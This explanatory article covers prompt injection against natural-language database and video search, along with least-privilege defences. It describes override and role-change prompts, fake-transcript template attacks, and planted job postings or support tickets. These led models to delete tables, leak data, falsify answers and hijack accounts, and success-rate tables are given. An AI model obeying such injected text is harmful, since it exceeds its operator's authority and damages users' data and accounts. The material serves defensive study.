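# Security of natural-language search over databases and recorded video: how generated queries are abused and how to prevent it

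## How a typed question becomes a database query or a footage search

Natural-language search lets people search a database or recorded camera footage using ordinary sentences. A sales manager types "Which five customers spent the most in September?", or a guard types "white van at the loading dock on Tuesday evening", and software turns the sentence into a search, runs it and shows the result. The idea is decades old. *NLI4DB*, a survey by Liu and Xu (2025), lists BASEBALL and LUNAR among the earliest such interfaces to databases. The software that translates the sentence is now usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. *Words Become SQL*, by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), describes developers building this kind of search into web dashboards and customer-support portals and connecting it to live production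 databases.

In older business software, a programmer wrote each query in advance and left blanks for the user to fill. A language model writes a new query for every question, based on whatever text it receives, and the software often runs that query before anyone checks it. Anyone who can get text into the model's input therefore has some influence over the query that runs.

### Tables, queries and accounts

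A relational database keeps its data in tables. In PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page from the manual of a widely used database system, a table is a named collection of rows; every row has the same named columns, and each column holds one type of data. Consider an invented company, a distributor of machine parts, with four tables:

| Table | Each row describes | Columns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| customers | a customer | id, name, email, city |
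| orders | an order | id, customer_id, placed_on, total |
| tickets | a support request | id, customer_id, opened_on, message |
| staff | an employee | name, site, hourly_wage, hours_worked, salary |

The staff table contains employees' pay, which most employees should not see. The message column in the tickets table contains whatever customers type into the support form, so people outside the company write part of its database.

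A query is a request written in a language the database can execute. For relational databases that language is SQL, and text-to-SQL is the step that turns a question in ordinary language into SQL. Besides reading data, SQL can create tables, insert and modify data, and define security rules, as Liu and Xu point out. Software that passes any SQL it receives to the database can therefore pass on a command to delete data.

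A database account is the identity under which a person or program logs in. Each account has rights, such as permission to read one table or change another, and the database checks every query against them. A web application commonly logs in with one account for all its users. Unless the application does something more, the database cannot distinguish a warehouse clerk's query from the finance director's. Pedro and colleagues add that assistants often hold broad credentials, so one bad query can do a lot of damage.

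### From question to answer

The distributor's sales dashboard has a question box, where the manager types the question about September's five biggest customers. Pedro and colleagues divide what happens next into three steps: generating a query, running it and writing an answer. Frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex (ready-made software for connecting language models to data) follow these steps.

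The application first assembles a prompt, the complete text that the model will receive. Most of it comes from a template that the developer set up beforehand. A typical template tells the model that it is an expert in PostgreSQL and that it should write a query for the question below, then answer from the result. The framework fills in two placeholders, one with the names and columns of the tables and the other with the user's question. Without the table descriptions, the model would have to guess that the date of an order is in a column called placed_on. But the descriptions also reveal the database's structure. If the developer lists every table, the prompt includes the staff table and its salary column, even though the search box is meant for sales questions. The template also tells the model to use only the listed tables, but nothing in the database enforces this instruction.

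The model replies with text that contains a generated query, meaning a query written by a language model and not by a programmer or the user. For the manager's question it could be this one:

```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.total) AS spent
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE o.placed_on >= DATE '2026-09-01'
  AND o.placed_on < DATE '2026-10-01'
GROUP BY c.id, c.name
ORDER BY spent DESC
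LIMIT 5;
```

The query reads two tables without changing them. The SELECT line returns each customer's name and the sum of that customer's orders. FROM and JOIN specify the two tables and match each order to its customer. WHERE keeps only the orders from September, GROUP BY totals them for each customer, and the last two lines sort the totals from highest to lowest and keep the top five.

The framework now extracts the SQL from the model's reply and runs it on the database under the application's account. The database treats this query like any other. It checks the account's rights, executes the query and returns five rows.

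The framework appends those rows to the same prompt and calls the model again, and the model writes a sentence, perhaps that Harrow Pumps came first with $48,200, followed by four others. In the simplest interfaces, the manager sees only this sentence. If the query had counted cancelled orders, the answer would read just as smoothly, which is one reason to display the SQL as well. Liu and Xu report that users tend to prefer an interface that lets them confirm the generated query. The second call also matters for security because the model reads whatever text the rows contain. For a question about support tickets, that text would include messages written by customers.

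### One query or several

The sequence just described is a chain, in which the steps are fixed, one query runs, and the model writes an answer. In an agent, the model receives a set of tools, such as "list the tables" or "run this query". Software calls the model repeatedly, each time adding the last tool's result to the prompt, until the model produces a final answer. According to LangChain's *Build a Question/Answering system over SQL data*, the main difference is that an agent can query the database in a loop as often as the question requires.

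Suppose the manager asks why Harrow Pumps ordered less in October. A chain can run only one query to find the answer. An agent like the one in LangChain's *Build a SQL agent* first fetches the list of tables, picks those that look relevant, and fetches their column descriptions. It then writes a query, has a language model check it for common mistakes, and runs it. If the database returns an error, the agent rewrites the query and tries again until one succeeds. It might compare monthly totals in the orders table, find the drop, and then read the customer's tickets for an explanation.

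This makes agents more useful but harder to secure. The check for common mistakes catches faulty SQL but does not establish whether the person asking may see the data, and it relies on a language model, the same kind of component that wrote the query. Retrying is also a risk, because a query refused for lack of permission returns an error like any other, and the agent may look for another route to the same data.

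The more important difference is that an agent can write another query after reading a row. If the row contains a support ticket, the ticket's text is in the prompt when the model writes its next query and can influence it. In a chain, that text can distort the written answer, but no further query follows. Pedro and colleagues attacked five open-source applications, including Na2SQL, which runs exactly one query per prompt. Attacks that needed a second query to write to the database therefore did not apply to Na2SQL, although planted text could still manipulate its answers. An agent may also have tools unrelated to SQL, such as one that sends email, which extends the possible harm beyond the database.

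### Prompt injection and least privilege

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions, the table descriptions, the user's question and the returned rows all as text in a prompt. Pedro and colleagues note that current models do not reliably keep instructions and data apart, even after further training. An attacker may type the text into the question box (direct injection) or leave it in stored data or footage that the model reads later while serving someone else (indirect injection).

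Least privilege means giving an account only the rights its task needs. The account behind the distributor's sales box needs to read customer and order records, but not to read staff records or delete anything. If it lacks those extra rights, the database will refuse any query that requires them, whatever led the model to write it. LangChain tells developers to scope database permissions as narrowly as possible and warns that this will "mitigate, though not eliminate" the risk. Some risk remains because a misled model can misuse the rights that legitimate questions need.

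### Searching footage in words

The distributor also has a recorder, the device or software that stores camera footage and controls access to it. The recorder serves 40 cameras and has its own question box, where the guard types the request about the white van.

Words can't be matched directly against raw video, so software computes searchable descriptions, tags or embeddings from the footage as it comes in. These make up the footage index. Products differ in what they index and in what a model does with the question.

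One design stores tags and searches them with a structured query. Video analytics software detects each object and records its type, its colour, the camera and the time. A language model then translates the guard's question into conditions on those fields: vehicle type van, colour white, camera at the loading dock, Tuesday from 17:00 to 21:00. *Semantic Search*, from the video surveillance company ACTi, works this way. Its language model maps the request onto structured metadata such as object type, colour and behaviour, and combines that with conditions on time and place. This design is closely related to text-to-SQL and has the strengths and limits of exact matching. If the analytics software tagged the van as grey under the dock lights, a search for white will miss it, and nobody can search for a property that has no tag.

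Similarity ranking does without the tags for appearance. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text or an image so that similar things have similar lists. Verkada, which sells cloud-managed cameras, explains its version in Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search*. Its cameras detect people and vehicles and cut out an image of each. A model of a type called CLIP, which handles both pictures and text, turns every cut-out into an embedding, and the system stores it. At search time the same model turns the words "white van" into an embedding *q*. The system then computes a score for each stored embedding *v*, the dot product

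*q · v* = *q*₁*v*₁ + *q*₂*v*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*v*ₙ,

and a higher score means a closer match. Before this arithmetic starts, ordinary filters for time range, camera and object type cut down the set of embeddings to compare. The question never turns into a command that a database executes, so the words in it can change the ranking but cannot order a deletion.

A score of this kind does not establish whether a white van was there. Frigate, an open-source recorder program, also uses CLIP models, and its *Semantic Search* explains that the same pair of text and image can score differently over time, and that the scores of right and wrong matches are often too close together for a fixed cut-off. Frigate therefore offers text-to-image search to people who will look at the results, and does not let these matches trigger automatic actions. Verkada applies a cut-off that it adjusts dynamically, but the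 guard has to look at the clips in either system.

Some on-site video recorders use the same technique. Hikvision's *AcuSeek NVRs for AI Video Search* describes network video recorders that build searchable profiles as footage arrives, convert a typed phrase into feature vectors (another name for embeddings) and match those vectors to the profiles. The lower-tier recorders take up to 64 cameras, enough for the distributor's 40, provided the cameras are Hikvision models with built-in analytics. SecurityWorldMarket's *First AI NVR powered by large-scale language and video models* (2025) reported at launch that the recorder processes all searches locally, so footage stays inside the customer's network.

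Many products mix tags and embeddings, because time and place fit easily into fixed fields and appearance does not. In Intel's *VLM Recall Search*, embeddings match appearance, a filter matches the time of capture, and a tag on each camera matches the location. In Security Center SaaS, Genetec's video platform, a user can ask for a white truck entering the car park yesterday afternoon, but Genetec's *About natural language search in Security Center SaaS* notes that a place counts only if it matches all or part of a camera's name. If the distributor had named its dock camera "Cam 12", the words "loading dock" would match nothing. We can picture the distributor's recorder as a mixed system of this kind, with cameras named after their locations.

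The newest design adds an assistant that searches the index. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes in writing what the cameras saw, and a language model answers questions by calling search tools and reading the results. Frigate has the main parts of this design. It can generate written descriptions of the objects it tracks, and Frigate's *Object Descriptions* explains that a single snapshot gives the model better detail but less evidence of which way something was moving. Frigate's *0.18.0 Beta 3*, a 2026 pre-release, adds a chat window where an agent can search tracked objects, find similar ones and inspect what a live camera shows.

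NVIDIA publishes a similar design as a reference architecture, a set of components that other companies use to build products. In NVIDIA's *Introduction*, one component captions video streams, another computes embeddings, and an agent calls tools for search, video understanding and clip retrieval. The agent splits a complicated question into smaller searches and checks the results before answering. In an example from NVIDIA's *Transform Video Into Instantly Searchable, Actionable Intelligence with AI Agents and Skills*, a user gives an agent three ten-minute warehouse videos and asks it to find workers climbing ladders and verify that they are wearing a hard hat and a safety vest. The agent uploads and indexes the videos, runs the searches, and returns a short report with screenshots.

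This kind of assistant is more like the database agent than a search box. Text from the footage enters the prompt and can influence the next tool call. Some of the tools also do more than search. The Frigate agent can turn camera features on and off and start a model that monitors a live camera, so a question typed into the chat window can change the surveillance system.

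## Who can steer a generated query, and how

A language model writes its query from everything in the prompt, and the person asking the question wrote only a small part of that. Some of the rest comes from people who have never seen the question box. For the distributor's sales search, the list looks like this:

| Who | What they contribute | When it reaches the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | The template and the table descriptions | With every question |
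| The asker | The question | Immediately |
| Customers | Support tickets, and the names and cities they register | When a query returns those rows |
| Suppliers of data | Imported rows, such as a purchased list of sales contacts | When a query returns those rows |
| Whoever trained the model | The examples it learned from | Before the distributor installs it |

Users are a risk even when they are all employees. A warehouse clerk has no right to see salaries, but the account that runs the queries may have access to them. Because the clerk can type anything into the search, they can attempt a direct injection to reach that data.

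Customers can't open the sales search, but text from their tickets can still reach the model, as can text from imported rows. Either can carry an indirect injection that an innocent user's question sets off. Someone who trains the model can also plant a behavior in it, such as writing a harmful query whenever a certain word appears. This is harder to spot because the prompt may contain no suspicious text.

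Making such a list for another database means noting who can write to each column that the interface can read. The data types narrow the list. The distributor's orders table contains only numbers and dates, so nobody can hide a sentence in it. The customers table has three text columns that outsiders fill in, and the message column in the tickets table can hold several paragraphs.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

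SQL injection, where an attacker sends commands to a database through a text field, is much older than language models. Suppose the distributor has an old web page where staff type a city and get a list of customers there. A careless programmer builds the query by pasting the typed city between two quotation marks. In SQL a quotation mark ends a piece of text, so someone who types one can end the city early and continue with SQL of their own. The database receives a single string, with nothing to mark which part the programmer wrote.

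The cure is a parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement:

```sql
SELECT name, email
FROM customers
WHERE city = $1;
```

The program first sends this text with a placeholder for the city. The database parses it and fixes the query's structure, which is to read two columns from one table and compare a third with a single value. The program then sends the typed city separately. If it contains SQL, the database looks for a city with that name and finds none. This works for every input, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee what an attacker might type.

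Text-to-SQL has no such fixed structure, because the model chooses the tables, columns and conditions after reading the untrusted text. Preparing the statement doesn't help, since the attacker has already influenced its structure. A flaw in Neuron, a PHP framework for building agents, demonstrated this. According to *CVE-2025-67510* in the US National Vulnerability Database, Neuron's tool for writing to MySQL databases used the prepare and execute calls, but the whole statement came from the caller, which in an agent means the model. The tool would therefore run a command to delete a table if the account's permissions allowed it. Version 2.8.12 fixed the flaw. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, state that prepared statements remain necessary wherever a program inserts a user's value into a query, but are insufficient once the model writes the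 query's structure.

Developers can regain the protection of parameterised queries by giving up free-form ones. Programmers write, say, thirty parameterised queries, and the model only picks one and supplies the values. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, lists this first among its recommendations to developers. The system then can't answer questions the programmers didn't anticipate. The fixed queries also need their own permission checks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a publicly documented case in which a shop's chatbot took an order number from the conversation and passed it to a lookup function that never checked whether the order belonged to the person asking. Because the order numbers followed a predictable pattern, an outsider could go through them and collect other customers' email addresses and shipping details without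 altering the query's structure.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C argues that security professionals who treat the two as the same problem will choose the wrong defences. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a good fix for SQL injection can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. Training a model to rank instructions above data, or marking the data sections in the prompt, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

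The post proposes another comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. Developers should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. An organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task.

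For text-to-SQL, the weakest step in this argument is the one from next-token prediction to "no cure, ever". The way a model works explains why nothing guarantees the separation of instructions from data, but not how often a well-trained model will fail, and David C hedges the claim accordingly. Models have become much harder to fool with simple tricks. Still, a parameterised query protects against every input, while a patient attacker can keep rephrasing a request until it gets past a model that resists 99 phrasings out of 100. Whoever decides which rights to give the sales search doesn't know how often the model will fail, so the NCSC's assumption is the safer basis.

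The argument also concerns only the model. The model outputs SQL, which has a strict grammar, so ordinary software can inspect the query. The database enforces rights, so it can refuse the query. David C likewise recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model. The post also cites a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For the distributor, once a customer's ticket is in the prompt, the agent should be able to do no more than that customer could. The rule is awkward to follow, since a manager who asks why Harrow Pumps ordered less wants the agent to read the tickets and then query the orders.

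### Seven attacks on a job board

Prompt-to-SQL (P2SQL) injection is prompt injection that produces a harmful SQL query. Pedro and colleagues named it and presented the first study of it at the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE).

The researchers built a small job marketplace to attack. Its database had one table of registered users, with their email addresses and phone numbers, and another of job postings, each with a title, description, company, location and salary. A chatbot answered questions such as which five jobs in London paid best. It ran on LangChain 0.1.0 and PostgreSQL, and its database account could read every table and execute any kind of statement. A read-only account would have stopped every attack that changed data.

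The attacker in this study uses a web browser to type into the chatbot and fill in the site's ordinary forms, but knows neither the source code nor the table names. The attacker wants to read private data, or to insert, change or delete records without authorisation. LangChain and LlamaIndex had nothing to prevent the model from revealing the database's structure, so the attacker could learn the table and column names by asking the model. The attacker then chose a target query and adjusted the wording of the request until the model produced it.

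Pedro and colleagues picked seven representative attacks and ran each 20 times against GPT-3.5, with the model's randomness set to zero. They tested both a chain and an agent where possible.

| Attack | Where the attacker's text was | Rules added to the prompt | Success, chain | Success, agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a table | Chat | No | 100% | 100% |
| Change records | Chat | No | 100% | 100% |
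| Copy out a whole table | Chat | No | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table despite a ban on changes | Chat | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a ban | Chat | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Falsify the answer given to another user | Job posting | Yes | 100% | 60% |
| Change a record during another user's question | Job posting | Yes | Not applicable | 100% |

The researchers had refined the wording of the attacks before measuring these percentages, which therefore show how reliably a working attack repeats, not how often a first attempt succeeds. Twenty runs also leave some room for error. If the runs were independent, then at 95% confidence, 20 successes out of 20 would put the true rate above about 86%, and 12 out of 20 would put it between 39% and 78%.

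The attacks in the top three rows required only a direct request. With LangChain's original template, the chatbot generated whatever query the user asked for, whether the user wrote it in SQL or described it in plain English.

### Why rules in the prompt failed

Users can get around rules added to the template. Pedro and colleagues first told the model not to allow any SQL statement that modifies the database. A blunt request to ignore the instructions and delete the users table then failed, but a slightly longer one that also gave the model a new role, as a database assistant permitted to run any SQL, worked.

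In *Words Become SQL*, a later magazine article, Pedro and colleagues describe a more elaborate version that exploits the layout of LangChain's prompt template. The template has labelled fields for the question, query, result and answer, and the model fills them in order. The attacker types text with the same labels, so that the prompt seems to contain an earlier exchange in which the assistant ran the forbidden command and reported success. The attacker then repeats the request as a new question, for which the model must write a real query. Because models tend to continue text consistently, the model repeats the command it appears to have just run, and this time the framework executes it.

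For the other ban, on reading, the researchers told the model to return only results belonging to the user who was asking, and they changed LangChain to insert the logged-in user's ID into the prompt. This stopped some attacks, but not those in which a user claimed to be someone else. The application had established who was logged in, but the model received both that fact and the attacker's claim as text and could not verify either. The warehouse clerk could try the same attack by claiming to be the head of personnel.

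Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed rules and worked examples might have resisted attacks for longer, but they know of no way to write a prompt that is provably safe against every input. A rule in a prompt is useful for preventing accidents. If only a sentence in a template keeps the clerk from reading the salary column, an auditor should count the column as exposed.

### Text that waits in the database

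Indirect injection reverses the order of events. The attacker acts first, then leaves, and the harm happens during somebody else's session.

In the simpler of the two indirect attacks, the attacker published a job posting whose description imitated the template's answer field and claimed that there were no job postings. When another user asked for jobs, the model generated a correct query, the database returned the postings, and the planted description entered the prompt with them. The model then told the user that there were no jobs, although the other postings were still in the database, unchanged. The attack worked every time on the chain and in 60% of runs on the agent. In the remaining runs, the agent either left out the planted posting or listed it with the others.

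The other attack needed an agent because it depended on running more queries after receiving the planted text. In the distributor's system, the attacker could be a customer who submits a support ticket containing instructions for the model. Some days later, the sales manager asks what customers have been complaining about this week. The agent queries the tickets table and receives the planted text along with the genuine complaints. Its next query replaces another customer's email address with the attacker's. It then fetches the information the manager wanted, and the manager sees an ordinary summary of complaints. The attacker requests a password reset for the other customer's account, and the reset message goes to the new address.

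Pedro and colleagues carried out this kind of account theft on their job board in all 20 runs. If the application used one account for everybody, the manager's rights would make no difference. Restricting the search box to trusted staff would not help because the attacker never uses it, though it is a reasonable defence against direct injection.

Indirect attackers are at a disadvantage when they can't see the system's replies. Someone typing into a chatbot sees each reply and can adjust the next attempt. An indirect attacker can do the same on a public job board by planting a posting and then asking about it. But a customer writing to the distributor can't see what happens inside the company and has to guess which tables exist and which tools the agent has.

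### Other models and real applications

To find out whether GPT-3.5 was unusually vulnerable, Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on a newer version of it and on six other models: GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and the openly available Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. They recorded whether each attack could succeed but gave no success rates. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run an agent, and Tulu was too erratic to test one of the indirect attacks even in a chain. The attacks worked in every case where the model ran well enough to test them. The only partial exception was the account theft on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Both models changed the victim's email address, but then either mentioned the change in the answer or kept repeating the update without ever answering. The researchers thought this happened because the models had trouble following complicated instructions, not because they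 detected the attack.

GPT-4 resisted best and needed more complex wording. Such wording often confused the weaker models, which fell for simpler versions.

The researchers also hired two outside security analysts to attack five open-source applications from GitHub, because a test application they had built themselves might be weaker than those in use. The analysts practised on the job board and then had at most three hours for each application. All attacks ran on local copies, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of attack, application and model, and an automated attack generator succeeded in 11.

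| Attack | Combinations where it applied | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get around a ban on changing data | 8 | 8 |
| Falsify an answer through planted text | 9 | 9 |
| Change a record through planted text | 6 | 5 |

The combinations that did not apply are just as useful to a developer. Dataherald, the most popular of the five applications, blocks write queries in its code, which ruled out both kinds of attack that change data, regardless of what the model had read. Na2SQL's limit of one query per prompt ruled out the multi-step attack. Some frameworks also cut off long query results, which made it harder to plant a complete set of instructions. None of these measures relies on the model's judgement. But falsified answers succeeded against every application, including Dataherald, because that attack needs only a permitted query and a model that reads the result.

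None of the five applications had rules about whose data a user could read, so there were none to bypass. They were also small projects in a young field, and Pedro and colleagues caution that they may not represent later applications. The results show that the weakness existed outside the laboratory's own code, but not what share of company databases has it.

### Tests on newer models

All these models date from 2023, so their success rates should not be read as a forecast for current models. In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven newer models on TicketOracle, a concert assistant that does not use SQL. Its only tool fetches a web address from inside the server. In a server-side request forgery attack, the attacker tries to make the assistant fetch addresses that outsiders cannot reach. The setup is still close to text-to-SQL, because the model has more access than the person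 asking and a tool executes what the model writes.

The researchers tried four direct attacks without protective rules in the prompt. They also planted instructions in a concert review. They tested those instructions both without rules and with a prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The table gives successes out of ten.

| Model | Probe the server | Read user records | Delete a record | Delete a record, empty reply | Planted review, rules in prompt |
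| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models now differ far more than they did in the earlier study. GPT-oss never leaked user records but deleted a record in every trial, which a buyer could not have predicted from the model's reputation. Rules in the prompt stopped all four direct attacks on all seven models, so they worked far better than the job board's rules.

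The rules gave mixed results against the planted review. Without them, the attack succeeded 6 times out of 10 on Llama, 5 on GPT-oss, and never on the other five models. With them, it never succeeded on GPT-oss but succeeded 10 times on Llama. The researchers had also changed the review to claim that the list of permitted addresses had just grown, so the increase doesn't show that the rules made Llama weaker. It does show that an attacker who can guess a rule can write a fake amendment to it.

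Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on the newer models, without success. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions no longer worked reliably. This is progress, and the job board's 100% figures are out of date for a system built on a good recent model. But the zero success rates are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. The researchers did not refine the prompts after they failed, as a determined attacker would. Even if the trials had been independent, ten failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. They were not independent, because all ten took place in one conversation, and Claude's refusals grew shorter and firmer as it went on.

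Databases call for further caution because a harmful query can look routine. Deleting a user through a hidden administrative address looks like an attack, but personnel departments regularly look up names and hourly wages. If the clerk asks for that data directly, the prompt contains nothing for a model to recognise as manipulation.

### Flaws with official numbers

Researchers and companies report software flaws to a public catalogue, where each one gets a CVE number. Several of these flaws are in frameworks that connect models to databases, and an auditor can check whether an organisation has installed the affected versions.

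NVD's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) describes a flaw in LangChain before version 0.0.247 that let a remote attacker obtain sensitive information through SQLDatabaseChain, the component that writes and runs a single query. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 7.5 out of 10. A related entry, GitLab's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023), identifies the cause as prompt injection, which allowed an attacker to execute arbitrary code against the SQL service in the same versions.

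Updating LangChain past 0.0.247 is not enough to prevent direct attacks. They all still worked on the job board, which ran the later version 0.1.0. The weakness comes from letting a model write queries that run under an account with broad rights, whereas a CVE entry describes a defect in certain versions of a component. The search box can therefore be unsafe even if a vulnerability scanner reports no known flaws.

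The magazine article prints the first of these numbers as CVE-2024-36189, probably a misprint for CVE-2023-36189, which does concern LangChain. The 2024 numbers on either side concern an unrelated product, the website management system Adobe Experience Manager, according to *CVE-2024-36188* (2024) and *CVE-2024-36190* (2024) from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Audit checklists should use the 2023 number.

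Moving search from an SQL database to a graph database does not protect it against prompt injection. A graph database stores nodes, such as people and companies, and the relationships between them, and programs commonly query it in a language called Cypher. LangChain's GraphCypherQAChain has a model write the Cypher. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-8309*, prompt injection in LangChain 0.2.5 could let an attacker read, change or delete the data, and reach the data of other customers who shared the database. The entry calls this SQL injection, although the generated queries are in Cypher.

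Assessors disagreed widely about how serious the flaw was. NVD scored it 9.8 out of 10, assuming an easy attack over the network with severe consequences. Huntr.dev, the bug-reporting platform that registered it, scored it 4.9, assuming a difficult attack from a local position with limited consequences. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* rates the impact as low, because LangChain's documentation already requires suitable access control and because an attacker needs an exposed entry point. Each rating can fit some installation. The 9.8 is fair for a public chatbot with an unrestricted account, while the lower ratings are closer for an internal tool with a narrow account. An organisation should therefore rate the flaw for its own set-up rather than copy a published score.

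Besides the entry for its write tool, the Neuron framework has one for a tool meant only for reading. NVD's *CVE-2025-67509* reports that an attacker could use this tool to write files to the database server.

### How often this happens outside the laboratory

Publicly confirmed attacks are rare. Pedro and colleagues write in the magazine article that public reports of customer databases dropped through P2SQL injection "remain rare", which they attribute to limited disclosure and the newness of these systems. Two vulnerability records are consistent with this. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) lists the exploitation status as "none" in an assessment from October 2024. GCVE's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) lists it as "poc", or proof of concept, which indicates a demonstration, not active attacks. In a real incident, the shop chatbot gave out other customers' addresses, but it used a fixed lookup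 and not a generated query.

Attacks may be more common than reports indicate, because some are hard to notice. A destroyed table gets noticed within minutes, but when a clerk uses the sales search to read the salary column, the database raises no error and the clerk leaves behind only one more SELECT query, under the same account as thousands of legitimate ones. The company may have no way to discover this later unless the application also stores the question and the name of the person who asked it.

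David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed calls are especially worth watching because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. For the distributor, several refused queries against the staff table from one login in one afternoon could be the first sign of an attempted attack.

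## Limiting what the database account can do and see

To apply least privilege to the distributor's search box, the administrator decides which questions it should answer, then gives its database account only the rights needed to answer them. The database refuses any query that needs more rights, whether an attacker manipulated the model, the model made an error, or the clerk asked for data that clerks may not see.

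### An account of its own

The search box should not share an account with the rest of the dashboard, which has to save orders and update addresses. In PostgreSQL, where an account is a kind of *role*, three commands set up a separate one:

```sql
CREATE ROLE sales_search LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO sales_search;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO sales_search;
```

The new account can log in but owns nothing. The second line lets it use the schema (a named group of tables) called public, and the third lets it read the orders table. The account can't read the staff table or change an order, and if a misled model writes a command to delete the orders table, PostgreSQL returns an error.

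Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave similar advice in September 2026, after a flaw in its own software. Its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets agents query PostgreSQL. The server used an incomplete blocklist to stop agents from changing data. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) tells users to upgrade, but describes a dedicated account with minimal rights as "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit regardless of what SQL reaches it. The bulletin also warns against connecting with an administrator account, which bypasses row-level security, can read stored credentials and can end other users' sessions.

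AWS suggests granting read access (SELECT) on the schemas the agent needs. The distributor's four tables are all in one schema, so this would expose too much, and the administrator should grant access to individual tables instead. PostgreSQL's built-in role pg_read_all_data is also too broad. According to PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles*, it allows reading every table and view, which here includes the salaries.

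If developers grant rights table by table, the search box can't read a new table until somebody adds it, and managers will complain that the assistant can't find last month's returns. A developer who tires of the complaints can configure PostgreSQL to make all future tables readable, but the next table might hold disciplinary records.

### Views and column grants

Managers also need customers' names, but the customers table contains email addresses, which questions about sales rarely require. A view, which is a stored query that other queries can use like a table, leaves them out:

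```sql
CREATE VIEW customer_list AS
  SELECT id, name, city
  FROM customers;
GRANT SELECT ON customer_list TO sales_search;
```

The search account has permission to read a view but not the table behind it. This works because PostgreSQL normally reads the table with the permissions of the view's owner. A view can leave out rows, such as orders from more than two years ago, or show only monthly totals. The developer describes the view, not the table, to the model.

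PostgreSQL also allows grants on individual columns. Suppose the managers want to ask which colleagues work at which site:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (name, site) ON staff TO sales_search;
```

The account cannot read wages or salaries, even to filter results. A query for people who earn more than $60,000 fails because the account needs permission to read every column the query uses, including those it doesn't display.

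If an administrator grants an account access to a whole table and then revokes access to the salary column, the account can still read that column. 2ndQuadrant's *GRANT*, a copy of a page from the PostgreSQL manual, explains that an operation on one column does not change a table-wide grant.

Column grants can make generated queries fail. In an example in PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a user may read eight of a table's nine columns, and a request for the whole table fails with "permission denied". Models often write SELECT \*, which requests all columns, so they would run into this error repeatedly. The same query works on a view, so views are usually less trouble for a search box. Neither method hides the names of tables and columns, which any PostgreSQL account can look up in the system catalogue, so the clerk could still learn that a salary column exists.

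Microsoft (2026) offers a comparable layer in its SQL MCP Server. An administrator lists the tables and views that the server exposes, can give columns aliases, and can limit which fields each role sees. This filtering happens outside the database, so the account the server connects with still needs narrow rights. Microsoft's simplified example gives anonymous callers every permission on a customers table, so it isn't suitable for production.

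### Functions that reach outside the tables

Some database functions read files on the server, start programs or connect to other databases. In PostgreSQL, the predefined roles pg_read_server_files, pg_write_server_files and pg_execute_server_program let an account access server files and run programs. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, these roles bypass the database's permission checks when accessing files, and their holders could use them to gain the rights of a superuser, which has full control of the database. The search account should not have any of these roles.

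AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a second flaw in the AWS MCP server. An attacker could plant a command in content that the server would process during somebody else's session. The command made PostgreSQL run a program on its host machine, even though the server was in its default read-only mode. The flaw affected only self-managed databases where the account was a superuser or had the right to run programs. With an account like sales_search, the command would have failed with a permission error.

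A 2026 flaw in another connector, Postgres MCP Pro, exposed files on the server. For this flaw, the news site Forkast likewise recommends using a database account without permission to read files.

Connections to other databases need separate attention. PostgreSQL lets every account call a newly installed function unless somebody revokes that right, and an extension called dblink adds functions that open such connections. If the distributor keeps its extensions in a schema of their own, one command closes them:

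```sql
REVOKE EXECUTE ON ALL FUNCTIONS IN SCHEMA extensions FROM PUBLIC;
```

PUBLIC stands for every account. Revoking the right from sales_search alone would do nothing, since the account has it through PUBLIC. The administrator has to revoke it from PUBLIC, then grant it again to the accounts that need it.

### A copy in place of the live database

A read replica is a copy of the live database that follows its changes and accepts no other writes, so nothing the search account sends to it can alter an order. The replica also keeps slow queries off the live database, although it still needs limits on time and cost. Answers from the replica may miss very recent changes.

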